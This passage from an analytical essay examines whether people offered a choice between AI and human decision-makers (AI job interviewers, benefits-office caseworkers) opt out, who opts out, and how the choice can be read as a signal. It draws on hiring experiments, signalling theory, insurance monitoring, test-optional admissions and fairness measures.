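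Jabarian and Henkel ran the experiment with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits for large American and European companies. The jobs were entry-level and paid roughly $280 to $435 a month. Between 7 March and 7 June 2025 the firm received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible for an interview. Its software randomly assigned 40,103 of these to an AI interviewer, 13,557 to a human recruiter, and 13,396 to a group that could choose between the two.

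Interviews took 10 to 20 minutes and covered up to 14 topics, from the applicant's commute to their career goals. Applicants who completed the interview took a half-hour test of English and analytical skills before a recruiter decided whether to offer them a job.

Recruiters made offers to 9.73% of applicants in the AI group and 8.70% in the human group, a relative difference of 12%. In the AI group, 6.62% of applicants started a job and 5.42% were still in it a month later, compared with 5.63% and 4.62% in the human group. These rates count everyone in each group, including people whose AI interview broke down for technical reasons. Only 15% of the firm's surveyed recruiters had predicted that the AI would lead to more offers.

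One likely reason is that the AI covered a median of nine topics per interview, compared with five for the recruiters. Recruiters scored AI-led interviews higher than their own, but they put less weight on those scores when deciding and more on the language test.

The firm made 6,319 offers in total, which leaves 1,236 for the group that could choose, an offer rate of 9.2%. If these applicants had received offers at the rate of whichever interviewer they picked, their rate would have been about 9.3%. So there is no sign that choosing itself made applicants much more or less likely to get an offer, though the group is too small to rule out a modest effect.

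### Most applicants chose the AI

Of the 13,079 people who made a choice, 78% picked the AI. The share was 82% among those who applied remotely and 69% among those who walked into one of the firm's offices.

Convenience could explain much of this. The web page where remote applicants chose said that an AI call could take place "at your convenience", while a call with a human would depend on the recruiter's availability. This was accurate, since the AI could call at any hour. But applicants were therefore choosing between an AI now and a human later, and their choices don't show which they would have picked if both had been equally quick.

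The lower share among walk-in applicants fits this explanation. They were already at an office with recruiters, so they probably had less to gain from the AI's flexible hours. But a recruiter also asked for their choice in person, and some may have found it awkward to say they would rather talk to a machine. Even so, more than two-thirds chose the AI, so flexible scheduling is probably not the whole explanation.

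Applicants who chose the AI for speed knew how soon they could interview, but not how long they would then wait for an offer. Among remote applicants who went on to start a job, the median time from application to interview was 0.32 days in the AI group and 0.51 in the human group, a difference of less than five hours. The median wait from interview to offer was 6.7 days in the AI group and 2.6 in the human group.

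Applicants' general opinion of AI seems to have mattered less to their choice than one might expect. The firm surveyed applicants about how AI would affect them at work. Among the 186 respondents who had been given a choice, 77% of those who expected a good effect had chosen to speak to the AI, as had 65% of those who expected a bad one. With so few respondents, the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

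According to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, the researchers also suggest that applicants may choose the AI because they see it as more objective and its interviews as more standardised. The survey offers some support, with about 6.0% of respondents in the human group reporting that they felt the interviewer had discriminated against them because of their gender, compared with 3.3% in the AI group. However, the first figure comes from only about 20 people, and applicants in the choice group had to choose before experiencing either interview.

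Walk-in applicants at the offices split about evenly between the AI and a human in the first week, but from the seventh week to the thirteenth between 72% and 78% chose the AI. Word may have spread that the AI interviews were tolerable, or the recruiters may have changed how they asked the question. Remote applicants chose the AI at a fairly steady rate throughout. An opt-out rate measured in the first few days may therefore be a poor guide to the rate an institution will settle at.

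### The people who chose a human scored slightly higher

Applicants who chose the AI averaged 3.14 out of 6 on the language test, compared with 3.37 for those who chose a human. On the analytical test, the AI group averaged 47.54 out of 100 and the human group 49.77. Jabarian and Henkel call this negative sorting into AI, meaning that lower-scoring applicants were more likely to choose it.

Part of the gap has nothing to do with choice. The test came after the interview, and only about a quarter of the people who chose an interviewer got as far as taking it. If the two kinds of interview discouraged or screened out different people, scores would differ even if everyone had picked an interviewer by tossing a coin. The groups without a choice make it possible to check:

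| | Chose AI | Assigned AI | Assigned human | Chose human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language test (1 to 6) | 3.14 | 3.18 | 3.27 | 3.37 |
| Analytical test (0 to 100) | 47.54 | 48.72 | 49.17 | 49.77 |

The two middle columns show randomly assigned groups, which differ by 0.09 points on the language test. That difference must come from the interview or from who stayed in the process long enough to take the test. It accounts for about two-fifths of the 0.23-point gap between people who chose the AI and those who chose a human. The remaining 0.14 points reflect who chose each option. On the analytical test, about a fifth of the gap also appears between the randomly assigned groups.

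The remaining differences are modest, and some of them reflect characteristics the firm could already see. Jabarian and Henkel compared choosers with people assigned the same interviewer, adjusting for factors such as gender, the office handling the application, the job and the week. None of the four differences was then statistically significant at the 5% level. But these characteristics still matter to an operator who compares the two tracks without adjusting for them. For example, if remote applicants tend to score lower and choose the AI more often, the people on the AI track will look weaker even if choice is unrelated to ability among both remote and other applicants.

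Another reason the people who chose the AI look so much like those assigned to it is that most applicants prefer the AI. If 78% prefer it, then about 78% of the people assigned to it would have chosen it anyway. The smaller group, those who chose a human, can differ more from everyone else. On the language test, they score 0.10 above the people assigned a human, while those who chose the AI score only 0.04 below the people assigned an AI. So when a small minority leaves an AI track, the people who remain can closely resemble the whole population even if those who leave are unusual.

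An applicant's choice of interviewer is a weak predictor of their scores, explaining less than 1% of the variation in either. Employers might still draw conclusions from the choice, a possibility that Chicago Booth discusses in its account of later research on the same applicants.

It is also unclear why stronger applicants tended to choose a human. They may have expected to make a better impression on a person, or weaker applicants may have been more nervous about being judged by one. Judging whether applicants chose well would require knowing how they would have done with the other interviewer, which the scores don't show.

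### Preferring a human is different from refusing an AI

Applicants assigned to the AI received the same invitation as those assigned to a human, so many of them probably learned that they would be speaking to a machine only when it introduced itself. In 5% of the AI interviews, the applicant said they were unwilling to continue with an AI. (Chicago Booth's *AI on the Job* gives 3.2%, from an earlier stage of the research.)

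In the choice group, 22% picked a human. Applicants were assigned to groups at random, so about the same share of those assigned to the AI would presumably have picked a human if asked. Most of them seem to have gone through with the AI interview anyway. Some may have objected more quietly, by disengaging. Jabarian and Henkel classed 12% of AI interviews as disengaged, meaning the applicant was distracted or unresponsive, compared with 7% of human interviews. But even if dislike of the AI caused all of that difference, the total who objected would be only about 10%.

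Most job applicants want the job enough to put up with an interviewer they would not have chosen. An institution without a human track therefore can't estimate the demand for one by counting the people who refuse the AI.

### How much weight the experiment can bear

The figures on choice come from the August 2025 version of the paper. The abstract of the 2026 version, which Jabarian and Henkel last revised in September, no longer mentions the choice group and focuses on applicants whose interviewer was assigned at random. However, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review that cites the newer version, still describes the choice group as one of three and notes that the headline results exclude it.

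In *The Cognitive, Behavioral, and Strategic Impacts of Voice AI* (2025), registered on the day the experiment began, Jabarian and Henkel planned to compare applicants who chose an AI or human interviewer with applicants assigned the same type, so they did not pick this comparison after seeing the results. The registration also covered many other outcomes and did not specify which applicant characteristics might predict the choice.

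The same document declares that neither author had a conflict of interest. On 1 August 2025, after the study ended but before the paper came out, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post as Chief AI Economist at PSG Global Solutions, along with a renewed five-year research partnership. The paper discloses both and states that the firm had no part in the analysis or the decision to publish. The firm did supply all the data and run the software that assigned applicants to groups, although the groups were well balanced on the characteristics the researchers could check.

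An adviser to a firm that uses AI interviewers has some reason to welcome the finding that applicants like them. But the paper also reports unfavorable results: weaker applicants were more likely to choose the AI, 7% of AI interviews failed for technical reasons, and hiring took slightly longer overall. The wording of the choice page casts more doubt on the 78% figure than the advisory role does. Repeating the study at an unconnected firm, with equal waits for AI and human interviewers, would resolve more of that doubt than any disclosure could.

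### What people say they want

In surveys, people tend to express reluctance about AI decisions. In a 2023 Pew survey that Wang and colleagues cite, about two-thirds of Americans said they would not want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions.

Wang and colleagues' own experiment is more informative, because respondents had to weigh one feature of a hiring system against another. They were about 27 percentage points more likely to pick a system if a human made the final decision, whether the AI screened applicants first or only made suggestions, than if the AI decided alone. Cutting the share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected from 30% to 10% raised the chance of picking a system by about 28 points. The opt-out raised it by 13 points and the appeal by 16, roughly the same as an explanation of the decision, while an independent audit for bias raised it by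 7.

The US and Philippine groups were answering different questions, so their results conflict less than they seem to. The US job seekers cared most about whether a human made the decision. In the Philippines a human always did, and applicants knew it, so choosing the AI meant giving up only a conversation with a human. Fewer applicants might have chosen the AI if it had also decided who got the job. The experiment doesn't show how many fewer, which seriously limits how well its 78% applies to a benefits office where the AI decides claims by itself.

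Another difference is that opting out had no drawback in the survey, whereas choosing a human interviewer in the Philippines usually meant a longer wait for the interview. People can sincerely value having the option of a human and still not use it when the AI is quicker.

The survey experiment also tested whether people want an opt-out in order to escape an inaccurate AI. People valued the opt-out about as much when the AI wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants as when it rejected 30%, although they should have valued it more at the higher rate if inaccuracy were their reason. The researchers could rule out a change of more than 3 percentage points in either direction. The same was true of the appeal, which is more surprising because an appeal is mainly for correcting wrongful rejections.

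Wang and colleagues think people may value these procedures partly because they show respect for the applicant. Older research supports this, finding that people judge a process fairer when they have had a say in it, even if they spoke too late to affect the result. But other explanations are possible. Respondents were not given an error rate for the human, so they could not tell how much an opt-out would help them. They may also have doubted that an employer with a bad AI would run a good appeal. And they valued the opt-out just as much when a human was already making the decision, which is odd if its purpose is to reach a human. Some may simply have preferred the column with more features marked "available".

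On any of these explanations, demand for an opt-out is a poor guide to the AI's accuracy. Respondents saw the error rate, but it didn't affect how much they wanted the option. This doesn't contradict the benefits-office example, where claimants act on what they know about their own records rather than on the AI's average error rate.

Other studies suggest that preferences between humans and algorithms vary a good deal. Bansak and Paulson (2024) had about 9,000 participants compare human and algorithmic decision-makers whose performance varied. Wang and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people often prefer a human, though the preference can depend on performance and context. But the participants were judging decisions about other people, and someone whose own application is at stake may react differently.

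In *Beyond algorithm aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) studied how people weigh control against outcomes. In three experiments with a total of 841 participants, people compared a human and an algorithm that could help them with a financial or romantic decision. The researchers varied how much control each would leave to the participant and how good the outcome would be. They found little sign that people reject algorithms by default. Participants cared about both control and outcomes, and the balance depended on the kind of decision. The researchers also argue that some earlier studies overstated people's hostility to algorithms by telling participants less about the algorithm's abilities than about the human's.

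### When there is no human to choose

Some people who dislike an automated process leave it altogether. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence in *A Brave New World of Hiring*. They advertised real jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States and received 3,296 applications. They assigned most applicants to a recorded interview, in which applicants answered questions on a website without a live interviewer. A smaller group had a live online interview with a human, and another had no interview.

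About 85% of applicants with no interview continued with their application. A live interview lowered this by 17 percentage points and a recorded one by 45, which implies that roughly 68% continued with a live interview and 40% with a recorded one. The live group had only 94 people, so its figure is rough, but the gap between live and recorded interviews is far too large to be due to chance. Women were about 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview.

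Humans were due to evaluate about half of the recorded interviews, so this result does not show how many people refuse to let an AI judge them. Avery and colleagues also asked more than 600 people interested in such jobs about hypothetical cases, and found two main reasons for the reluctance to do recorded interviews. People assumed that an employer using them had invited far more candidates, so their own chances were worse. That reason would apply whether a human or an AI evaluated the recording. They also thought the process was less fair.

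The format seems to matter more than the presence of AI. In the Philippines, the AI asked questions and followed up on the answers, and applicants assigned to it were more likely than the others to get a job. A recorded interview involves no conversation, even if a person watches it later. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* mentions earlier research that examined two-way communication as a possible reason applicants find highly automated interviews less acceptable. This comparison is only suggestive, because the jobs and countries also differed, and programmers in the United States may have had more alternatives than call-centre applicants in Manila.

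Some of the women who dropped out might have done better with the AI than with a recruiter, though nobody can check because they never recorded an interview. Avery and colleagues had both professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool score the completed interviews. The AI gave women higher scores than the recruiters did, and the share of women on a shortlist based on its scores was over 10 percentage points higher. Its scores were also at least twice as good at predicting who would be doing well in the job market a year later.

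An opt-out might have kept some of these applicants. It would also have given the employer a record of who opted out of the AI. Without that record, the employer can't distinguish applicants who give up because of the AI from those who found another job or lost interest. Similarly, if a benefits office offered no caseworkers, some claimants might never finish the form, and the office would see nothing unusual in its statistics on the AI's decisions.

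### The setting decides who leaves

The kinds of people who leave differ by setting. In the Philippines, slightly stronger applicants avoided the AI. In the American study, women gave up more often than men. At airports, knowledge and nerve probably matter most. None of these studies found that people left mainly because the AI would have got their case wrong, though none was designed to test that.

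In the benefits office example, the number of errors depends on who opts out. Originally, 1,200 claimants opt out, and most of them have the unusual records that the AI handles badly. The AI then makes 500 errors and the caseworkers make 120, for a total of 620. If the same number opt out for reasons unrelated to their records, such as a quiet week at the caseworkers' desk, then 12% of claimants with unusual records leave, as do 12% of the rest. The AI now makes 704 errors on the 8,800 claims it decides, and the caseworkers still make 120. The total is 824, slightly more than the 800 errors the office would make if it offered no choice.

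## What happens when the choice itself is used as evidence about a person?

At the benefits office, 800 of the 1,200 claimants who opt out have unusual records. That is two in three, compared with one in ten among all claimants. A caseworker who knows only that someone opted out can therefore guess that the person's record is probably unusual. The guess does no harm if it leads the caseworker to read the file more carefully, but it does if the caseworker takes the request as a sign of a weak or dishonest claim.

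Suppose suspicion of this kind raises the caseworkers' error rate on these claims from 10% to 20%. They make 120 more errors a month, 80 of them on people with unusual records. Those people would still do worse with the AI, which would be wrong about 35% of their claims, but the 400 people from group A who opted out would do better with it, because it is wrong about only 5% of theirs. If those 400 hear about the suspicion and go back to the AI, everyone who still opts out will have an unusual record, and caseworkers will be able to infer this from the request alone.

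### Three ways an employer can treat the choice

Employers have a stronger reason than benefits offices to treat the choice as evidence about a person, because they are trying to select the best applicants. Brian Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi analyse this in *Choice as Signal*, a working paper based on the Philippine hiring experiment. According to Chicago Booth, their model covers three cases: the employer ignores which interviewer an applicant chose, the employer uses the choice without applicants realising, and both sides understand that the choice conveys information.

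A candidate's choice of interviewer can convey information about their ability if one interviewer is more accurate than the other. HCL Review's *AI Adoption as Screening Design* (2026), a retelling of the model, explains that strong candidates may prefer an accurate interviewer, while weak ones may prefer an erratic interviewer whose mistakes could get them hired.

A hypothetical example shows how the results follow. A firm has 100 strong applicants and 100 weak ones. Its accurate interviewer passes 90% of the strong and 10% of the weak, and its erratic interviewer passes 70% of the strong and 30% of the weak. A strong hire gains the firm 1 and a weak hire loses it 2, so it should hire only applicants who are more than two-thirds likely to be strong.

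| | Strong applicants who get jobs | Weak applicants who get jobs | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewers assigned at random | 80 | 20 | 40 |
| Choice, which the firm ignores | 90 | 30 | 30 |
| Choice, which the firm uses without applicants knowing | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Choice, which both sides know the firm uses | 90 | 10 | 70 |

Under random assignment, each interviewer sees half of each group. Of the people the erratic interviewer passes, 70% are strong, so the firm hires anyone who passes with either interviewer.

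When the firm offers a choice of interviewer but doesn't use that choice as evidence about applicants, strong applicants pick the accurate interviewer and weak ones pick the erratic one. More applicants of both kinds are hired. The firm is worse off, because ten extra weak hires cost it more than ten extra strong hires bring in. In Jabarian and Reshidi's model, total hiring also rises, leaving workers better off and the firm worse off.

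Next, the firm notices that everyone who picks the erratic interviewer is weak, and it stops hiring them. If applicants don't realise this, no weak applicant gets a job. In Jabarian and Reshidi's less extreme version, the firm hires much more accurately. High-ability applicants consistently benefit, and low-ability applicants are worse off.

Once applicants understand what the firm is doing, the weak ones switch to the accurate interviewer, who passes 10 of them. That is better than none but half as many as under random assignment. Jabarian and Reshidi also find that low-ability applicants remain worse off than under random assignment, while the firm and high-ability applicants gain slightly. The invented firm's gain is much larger because its two interviewers differ so much.

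Weak applicants do better under random assignment because half of them get the erratic interviewer without asking for one, so the firm has no reason to suspect them. When they choose their interviewer, they can avoid suspicion only by giving up the erratic one.

It is debatable how unjust this is. The firm could get the result in the last row without offering any choice, by sending everyone to the accurate interviewer. Weak applicants lose the chance to benefit from someone's mistakes, and an employer could reasonably argue that nobody is entitled to that. But this argument fails when people avoid a track because it misjudges them. A claimant who has worked abroad for years may be entitled to a benefit and still have good reason to avoid the AI. If the office marks that claimant down for opting out, it penalises them for the AI's weakness.

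### What the experiment observed and what the model adds

In the experiment, researchers observed which interviewer applicants picked, how they scored, whether a recruiter made them an offer and whether they stayed in the job. The gains and losses in the three situations come from the model. The finding that combining human and AI screening works best comes from simulations of the model, because the experiment gave each application only one interviewer.

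The experiment most resembles the case of the employer that ignores the choice. Jabarian and Henkel report that the firm told recruiters to apply the same criteria to everyone. Recruiters couldn't see whether remote applicants, who made up about three-quarters of the choice group, had picked their interviewer or been assigned one by the software. Recruiters at the walk-in offices did know, because they had asked applicants which interviewer they wanted.

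In the model, an employer that ignores the choice makes more hires. The experiment shows no sign of this, since the choice group's offer rate fell between those of the two assigned groups. But the choice group was too small to rule out a modest increase, so this result doesn't refute the model.

An employer in this setting would also learn little from the choice, because it was only weakly related to test scores, which the recruiters already had. The choice might reveal more about qualities the test doesn't measure, such as whether someone will stay in the job.

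These results may still change. Florida State University's *FSU economics professor studying AI's impact on hiring* (2026) reported in August that Reshidi, Jabarian and Henkel would contribute a chapter on their hiring research to a volume due in January and submit the work to a journal.

### How silence becomes bad news

The idea that people can lose by declining a voluntary test is much older than AI interviews. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analysed sellers who can prove how good their product is but don't have to. A seller with a good product will prove it. Buyers know this, so they assume that a seller who offers no proof has a worse-than-average product, which gives the next-best sellers a reason to prove their quality too.

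The same reasoning applies to a choice of tracks. Suppose applicants fall into five equal groups, with abilities from 1 to 5. An AI test measures ability exactly. The alternative is a chat with a recruiter that reveals nothing about ability, so the employer assumes everyone who chooses the chat has the average ability of that group.

1. If everyone takes the chat, the employer credits them all with 3. The 4s and 5s can do better by taking the test, so they switch.
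2. The people left have an average of 2, so the 3s switch.
3. The average is now 1.5, so the 2s switch.
4. Only the 1s still take the chat, and the employer credits them with 1.

Economists call this process unravelling. The test remains voluntary, but nearly everyone ends up taking it, and the few who don't reveal their ability by declining.

Complete unravelling requires an accurate, free test that everyone knows about and an employer who draws the right conclusion from a refusal. Real two-track systems rarely meet these conditions. An AI interview is far from exact, and a conversation with a recruiter normally reveals a lot about the applicant, so neither side has to rely on the choice of interview alone.

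### What stops the unravelling

Some people will accept a lower rating to avoid the time and stress of the test. Suppose taking it is as bad for an applicant as losing 1.2 points from their rating. The 5s still switch to the test, which lowers the average of the rest to 2.5, and then the 4s switch too. The 3s stay with the chat, where they are rated 2, because a test rating of 3 would be worth only 1.8 to them after subtracting the 1.2 points.

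Ignorance also stops the process. Suppose the test is free, but half of each group never learns that it exists. The 3s, 4s and 5s who know about it take it. Everyone else takes the chat, and their average ability is about 2.6. If the employer assumes that average for everyone who takes the chat, it overrates the 1s and 2s but underrates abler people who didn't know about the test, including the 5s. If people are as poorly informed as many of the travellers in the airport survey, treating silence as evidence against them will often penalise people who didn't know they had a choice.

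The arithmetic is the same if half of each group knows about the test but dislikes dealing with machines. People avoid AI for many reasons unrelated to ability, including privacy and habit. The recorded interviews that Avery and colleagues studied put off many of the most qualified applicants, so an employer who took reluctance as a sign of weakness would have misjudged them.

Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, make this point more generally about cover letters and other materials that applicants can polish with AI. In their model, applicants differ in hidden quality and in how easily they can produce an impressive report. As the differences in ease grow, a good report becomes weaker evidence of quality, and the hiring rule that is best for society comes close to ignoring reports and selecting on visible qualifications, such as credentials and work history. This builds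 on a 2019 paper in which Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik showed that a signal becomes muddled when people differ in their ability to game it. By analogy, an applicant's choice of interviewer is weak evidence about them if it mostly depends on their schedule or their nerves.

The result assumes that, among applicants with the same visible qualifications, skill at producing reports is unrelated to hidden quality. Qian and Yu acknowledge evidence that AI writing help benefits weaker applicants most, which could make that assumption false. The same issue arises when applicants choose their interviewer. If nervous applicants avoid human interviewers and nervousness also affects job performance, the choice is evidence about how well they would do the job.

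Applicants may also keep putting effort into a signal that is no longer useful. In Qian and Yu's model, an employer that ignores applicants' effort can require reports that hardly affect whom it hires, and that effort can cancel out nearly all the benefit of getting the job. Something similar would happen if applicants waited days for a human interviewer because they feared that choosing the AI looked bad, but the employer learned almost nothing from their willingness to wait.

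Finally, decision-makers may not be suspicious enough of people who opt out. In laboratory experiments by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, one player saw a secret number and could reveal it or stay silent, and another player had to guess it. Players with low numbers often stayed silent, and the guessers tended to guess too high in response to silence. Recruiters with hundreds of files to read may be no more suspicious than the guessers. But software that looks for patterns in past hiring data could pick up a connection between opting out and being a weaker candidate, without anyone intending it to.

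### Drivers who let their insurer monitor them

Car insurance offers a good test of the theory, because insurers can eventually see from claims who drove safely. In *Buying Data from Consumers* (2021), Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman studied a large US insurer that invited new customers to let it track their driving for a limited period. Drivers got a discount for joining and could earn another on later premiums if they drove well. The researchers combined the insurer's records with competitors' prices to study how drivers chose among insurers as well as whether they accepted monitoring.

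Safer drivers were more likely to join the monitoring program, as the theory predicts. But drivers also became about 30% safer while the insurer was monitoring them. An insurer that compared the claims of drivers who joined and drivers who didn't during that period would overestimate how much the choice revealed about a driver. The researchers could separate the two effects because the monitoring was temporary. The extra care should fade once monitoring ends, so any difference that remains should reflect the kind of driver who joined.

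Most drivers declined to join, even though many safe ones could have saved money by doing so, so the system did not unravel. Jin and Vasserman attribute the low take-up to large frictions for drivers, including a dislike of being monitored. The insurer had to offer generous discounts to attract those who did join.

When few people join, everyone else pays only slightly more. Suppose 15% of drivers join and cost 20% less to insure than the average driver. The other 85% cost only about 3.5% more than average, which gives few of them a new reason to join. If half of all drivers joined and were 20% cheaper, the rest would cost 20% more than average, so declining would start to look expensive. Similarly, people in a two-track system could face little pressure to accept an AI assessment while most others decline it, but much more once those who decline are a small minority.

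### Applicants who withhold their test scores

During the pandemic, many US universities began letting applicants decide whether to submit admissions test scores. If admissions officers treated every missing score as a bad one, all but the weakest applicants would have to submit theirs.

In *Test-Optional Admissions*, Wouter Dessein, Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik (2025) use a theoretical model to suggest why a university might not do this. They don't measure how real applicants behaved. In the model, the university wants to admit some students whom outsiders, such as alumni or politicians, would reject. Admitting someone with a visibly low score attracts criticism. If an applicant withholds their score, outsiders can judge the decision only by the typical applicant who withheld one, so the university can admit some of the students it wants with less criticism.

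The university commits in advance to treating a missing score as a particular number. Applicants with higher scores submit them and the rest don't. Unravelling stops there, because the university doesn't lower the number when it sees who hasn't submitted a score. In the example with five groups, an employer could promise to credit everyone who takes the chat with 3. The 4s and 5s would take the test and nobody else would need to. The drawback is that the employer would overrate the people who took the chat, whose true average is 2.

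In *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants* (2025), Bruce Sacerdote, Douglas Staiger and Michele Tine studied Dartmouth College's admissions records, including scores that applicants had withheld. They found that many high-scoring applicants from disadvantaged backgrounds withheld scores that would have helped them. Submitting a score more than tripled such an applicant's chance of admission. Dartmouth judges scores in light of an applicant's school and circumstances, so a score below the college's average could still be impressive, but applicants couldn't easily know that. Dartmouth announced in 2024 that it would require tests again.

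The theory assumes that strong candidates know they are strong and know how the decision-maker will interpret the evidence. At Dartmouth, disadvantaged applicants were the most likely to misjudge this. Claimants at a benefits office face a similar problem if nobody tells them how often the AI misjudges records like theirs.

### Hiding the choice

A decision-maker who doesn't know which track someone chose can't hold the choice against them. The choice is hard to hide when the human track is a conversation with the decision-maker. In the Philippines, the recruiter who conducted an interview also evaluated it, and recruiters knew which interviews the AI had conducted.

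Remote recruiters still couldn't tell who had made a choice, because the firm had assigned most applicants at random. Only about one in five of the remote applicants who went to the AI had picked it. A benefits office could create the same uncertainty by taking a random tenth of the claims from people who stayed with the AI and sending them to caseworkers without labelling them. The chance that any given claim sent to a caseworker involved an unusual record would then fall from 67% to 39%. But the caseworkers' workload would grow by nearly three-quarters, from 1,200 claims to 2,080, and there would be about 38 more errors a month, because caseworkers are less accurate than the AI on most claims.

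The opt-out is no longer hidden if the claimant mentions it or the file contains the request. To keep it hidden, an office would have to store the request separately and tell claimants not to mention it.

### Forbidding its use

Some laws already protect people from being penalized for their choice. California's ban on retaliation against people who opt out draws on the state's main privacy statute, which generally bars a business from refusing service, charging more or providing worse service because someone used their privacy rights. The statute also protects employees and job applicants. It allows price differences that are reasonably related to the value of the person's data, which leaves room for discounts like the car insurer's. In the EU, consent to an automated decision is not freely given if refusing would harm the person.

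It is less clear whether these rules prohibit drawing an inference from the choice to opt out. An employer who marks an applicant down for opting out could claim to be predicting performance rather than punishing the applicant. The effect on the applicant is the same, so a rule meant to protect the choice should explicitly bar decision-makers from using it as evidence.

Such a rule would be difficult to enforce. A recruiter can give a vague reason for a rejection, and software can infer the choice from the format of an interview or the time it took to schedule. Comparing outcomes on the two tracks won't show whether the choice affected decisions, because different kinds of people choose each track. A regulator could instead give decision-makers matched files that differ only in whether the applicant opted out, and see whether the decisions differ.

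A ban on using the choice as evidence may also lead employers to withdraw the choice. In the invented hiring case, the firm gets a value of 30 if it offers a choice but must ignore what applicants choose, 40 if it assigns them at random, and 70 if it sends them all to the accurate interviewer. A benefits office would lose less from a ban, since it is supposed to pay everyone who is entitled and has no reason to rank them.

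People also have to believe that caseworkers follow the ban. If a false rumour that caseworkers distrust people who opt out persuaded all 1,200 of them to stay with the AI, the office's errors would rise from 620 to 800 a month, even though no caseworker had treated anyone unfairly.

### Assigning tracks at random

When people are assigned to tracks at random, no one can infer anything about them from their track. Chicago Booth suggests that policies to protect vulnerable applicants may need to require arbitrary assignment or limit how employers use personal data.

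The second suggestion suits the weak applicants in the hiring model better than it suits people whom an AI misjudges. If the benefits office sent 1,200 claims to caseworkers at random, it would make 824 errors a month instead of 620, the same number as if people opted out for reasons unrelated to their records. Random assignment would spare claimants with unusual records any suspicion about their choice, but it would leave 880 of them with the AI.

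An optional route can also be designed so that declining it does no harm. In the hiring rule that Qian and Yu propose, the employer admits applicants with strong visible qualifications directly and lets some of those it would otherwise reject try to qualify through a report. Those who don't try are no worse off, because they would have been rejected anyway. A benefits office could similarly approve clear claims automatically and offer everyone else a caseworker before any refusal. Claimants would then have little reason to fear that asking for a person could turn an approval into a refusal.

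## Does the choice make decisions fairer?

Even if caseworkers never hold an opt-out against anyone, whether the option makes the benefits office fairer depends partly on what people mean by fairness. Some want wrong decisions to fall evenly on groups A and B. Others ask whether everyone can use the opt-out, or whether offering it shows claimants respect, whatever the outcome of their claims. An office can do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

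### How the errors fall

When the AI decides every claim, it errs on 5% of group A's claims and 20% of group B's. In the original example, opt-outs halve group B's error rate to 10%. The AI makes 50 errors on the 1,000 people with ordinary records and 70 on the 200 people with unusual records who stay, and caseworkers make 80 on the 800 who opt out, for a total of 200 errors in 2,000 claims. Group A's rate rises to 5.25%, because caseworkers make 40 errors on the 400 people who opt out, where the AI would have made 20. The office's overall error rate falls from 8% to 6.2%.

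If nobody in group B has heard of the option, all 1,200 people who opt out come from group A. Group B's rate then stays at 20%, group A's rises to 5.75%, and the overall rate is 8.6%, which is worse than letting the AI decide every case.

Nobody in group B has gained anything, but the usual measures of inequality would still show a small improvement. The gap between the groups shrinks from 15 percentage points to 14.25, and the ratio of group B's error rate to group A's falls from 4 to about 3.5. Both changes happen only because group A is doing worse, which philosophers call levelling down. An office that wants to know whether its opt-out helps should therefore compare each group's error rate before and after, and not only the gap.

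| Who decides | Group A's error rate | Group B's error rate | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, for everyone | 5% | 20% | 8% |
| Caseworkers, for everyone | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI, with the original opt-outs | 5.25% | 10% | 6.2% |
| AI, with opt-outs only from group A | 5.75% | 20% | 8.6% |
| AI for group A, caseworkers for group B | 5% | 10% | 6% |
| Caseworkers for unusual records, AI for the rest | 5% | 7.5% | 5.5% |

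The opt-out reduces the office's errors only if more than one in six of the people who use it have unusual records. When someone with an unusual record opts out, the chance of a mistake falls from 35% to 10%, which reduces the expected number of errors by 0.25. Anyone else who opts out increases it by 0.05, so one person with an unusual record offsets five without. In the original example, two in three of the people who opt out have unusual records.

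A group's average error rate can also hide much higher rates for some of its members. After the original opt-outs, group B's error rate is 10%, but the 200 people with unusual records who stayed still face a rate of 35%. *Preference-Informed Fairness* (2019) criticizes group measures in general for protecting only the average member of a group, which can permit blatant unfairness to individuals and even to large subgroups.

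### An equal right that people can't equally use

In the case where everyone who opts out comes from group A, the group that needs the option gets nothing from it, even though every claimant has the same right to a caseworker. Airport travelers also have an equal right to decline a face check, but those who read neither English nor Spanish can't learn about it from a sign in those languages.

Comparing the groups' opt-out rates is a poor way to check for this problem. If a random 12% of each group left, the rates would be equal, but the office would make more errors than with no opt-out at all. A more useful measure would be the share of people who get a caseworker among those whom the AI serves worse than a caseworker would. That share is 80% in the original example, 12% if people leave at random, and zero if only group A has heard of the option.

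Unequal access also affects who takes the blame. In *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, a pilot survey, one participant worried that consent could shift responsibility for AI from health professionals to their patients. A benefits office might similarly say that the 200 people with unusual records who stayed had accepted the AI. That defence is reasonable only if they knew they could leave and had some idea of the risk of staying. Otherwise the office has made them responsible for a problem it was better placed to notice.

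If the office can identify unusual records itself, it doesn't need to wait for claimants to ask for a caseworker. Sending all 1,000 unusual records to caseworkers would reduce the overall error rate to 5.5%, lower than the opt-out achieves, and would need fewer caseworkers. The best argument for an opt-out on accuracy grounds is that claimants may know things about their records that the office doesn't.

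### Fairness tests based on preference

Many tests of fairness in machine learning require some kind of parity. Parity in treatment means that the system doesn't use people's group membership, such as their sex or race, and parity in impact means that each group gets favourable results at the same rate. In *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017) argue that these requirements can be too strict, because they sometimes rule out a system that every group would prefer.

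They illustrate this with an invented case in which one piece of information predicts success well for women and another predicts it well for men. The most accurate single model that ignores sex rejects all the men. If the model must also accept men and women at the same rate, it does so by wrongly rejecting women. Separate models for each sex are more accurate and give both groups more favourable results than the equal-rate model does.

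Zafar and colleagues propose two tests to replace parity. B(g, m) is the share of group g that gets a favourable result from model m.

- Preferred treatment requires that B(g, g's own model) is at least as high as B(g, any other group's model), for every group g. No group would gain by swapping models with another.
- Preferred impact requires that B(g, the new system) is at least as high as B(g, a system with parity in impact), for every group g. No group loses from the departure from parity.

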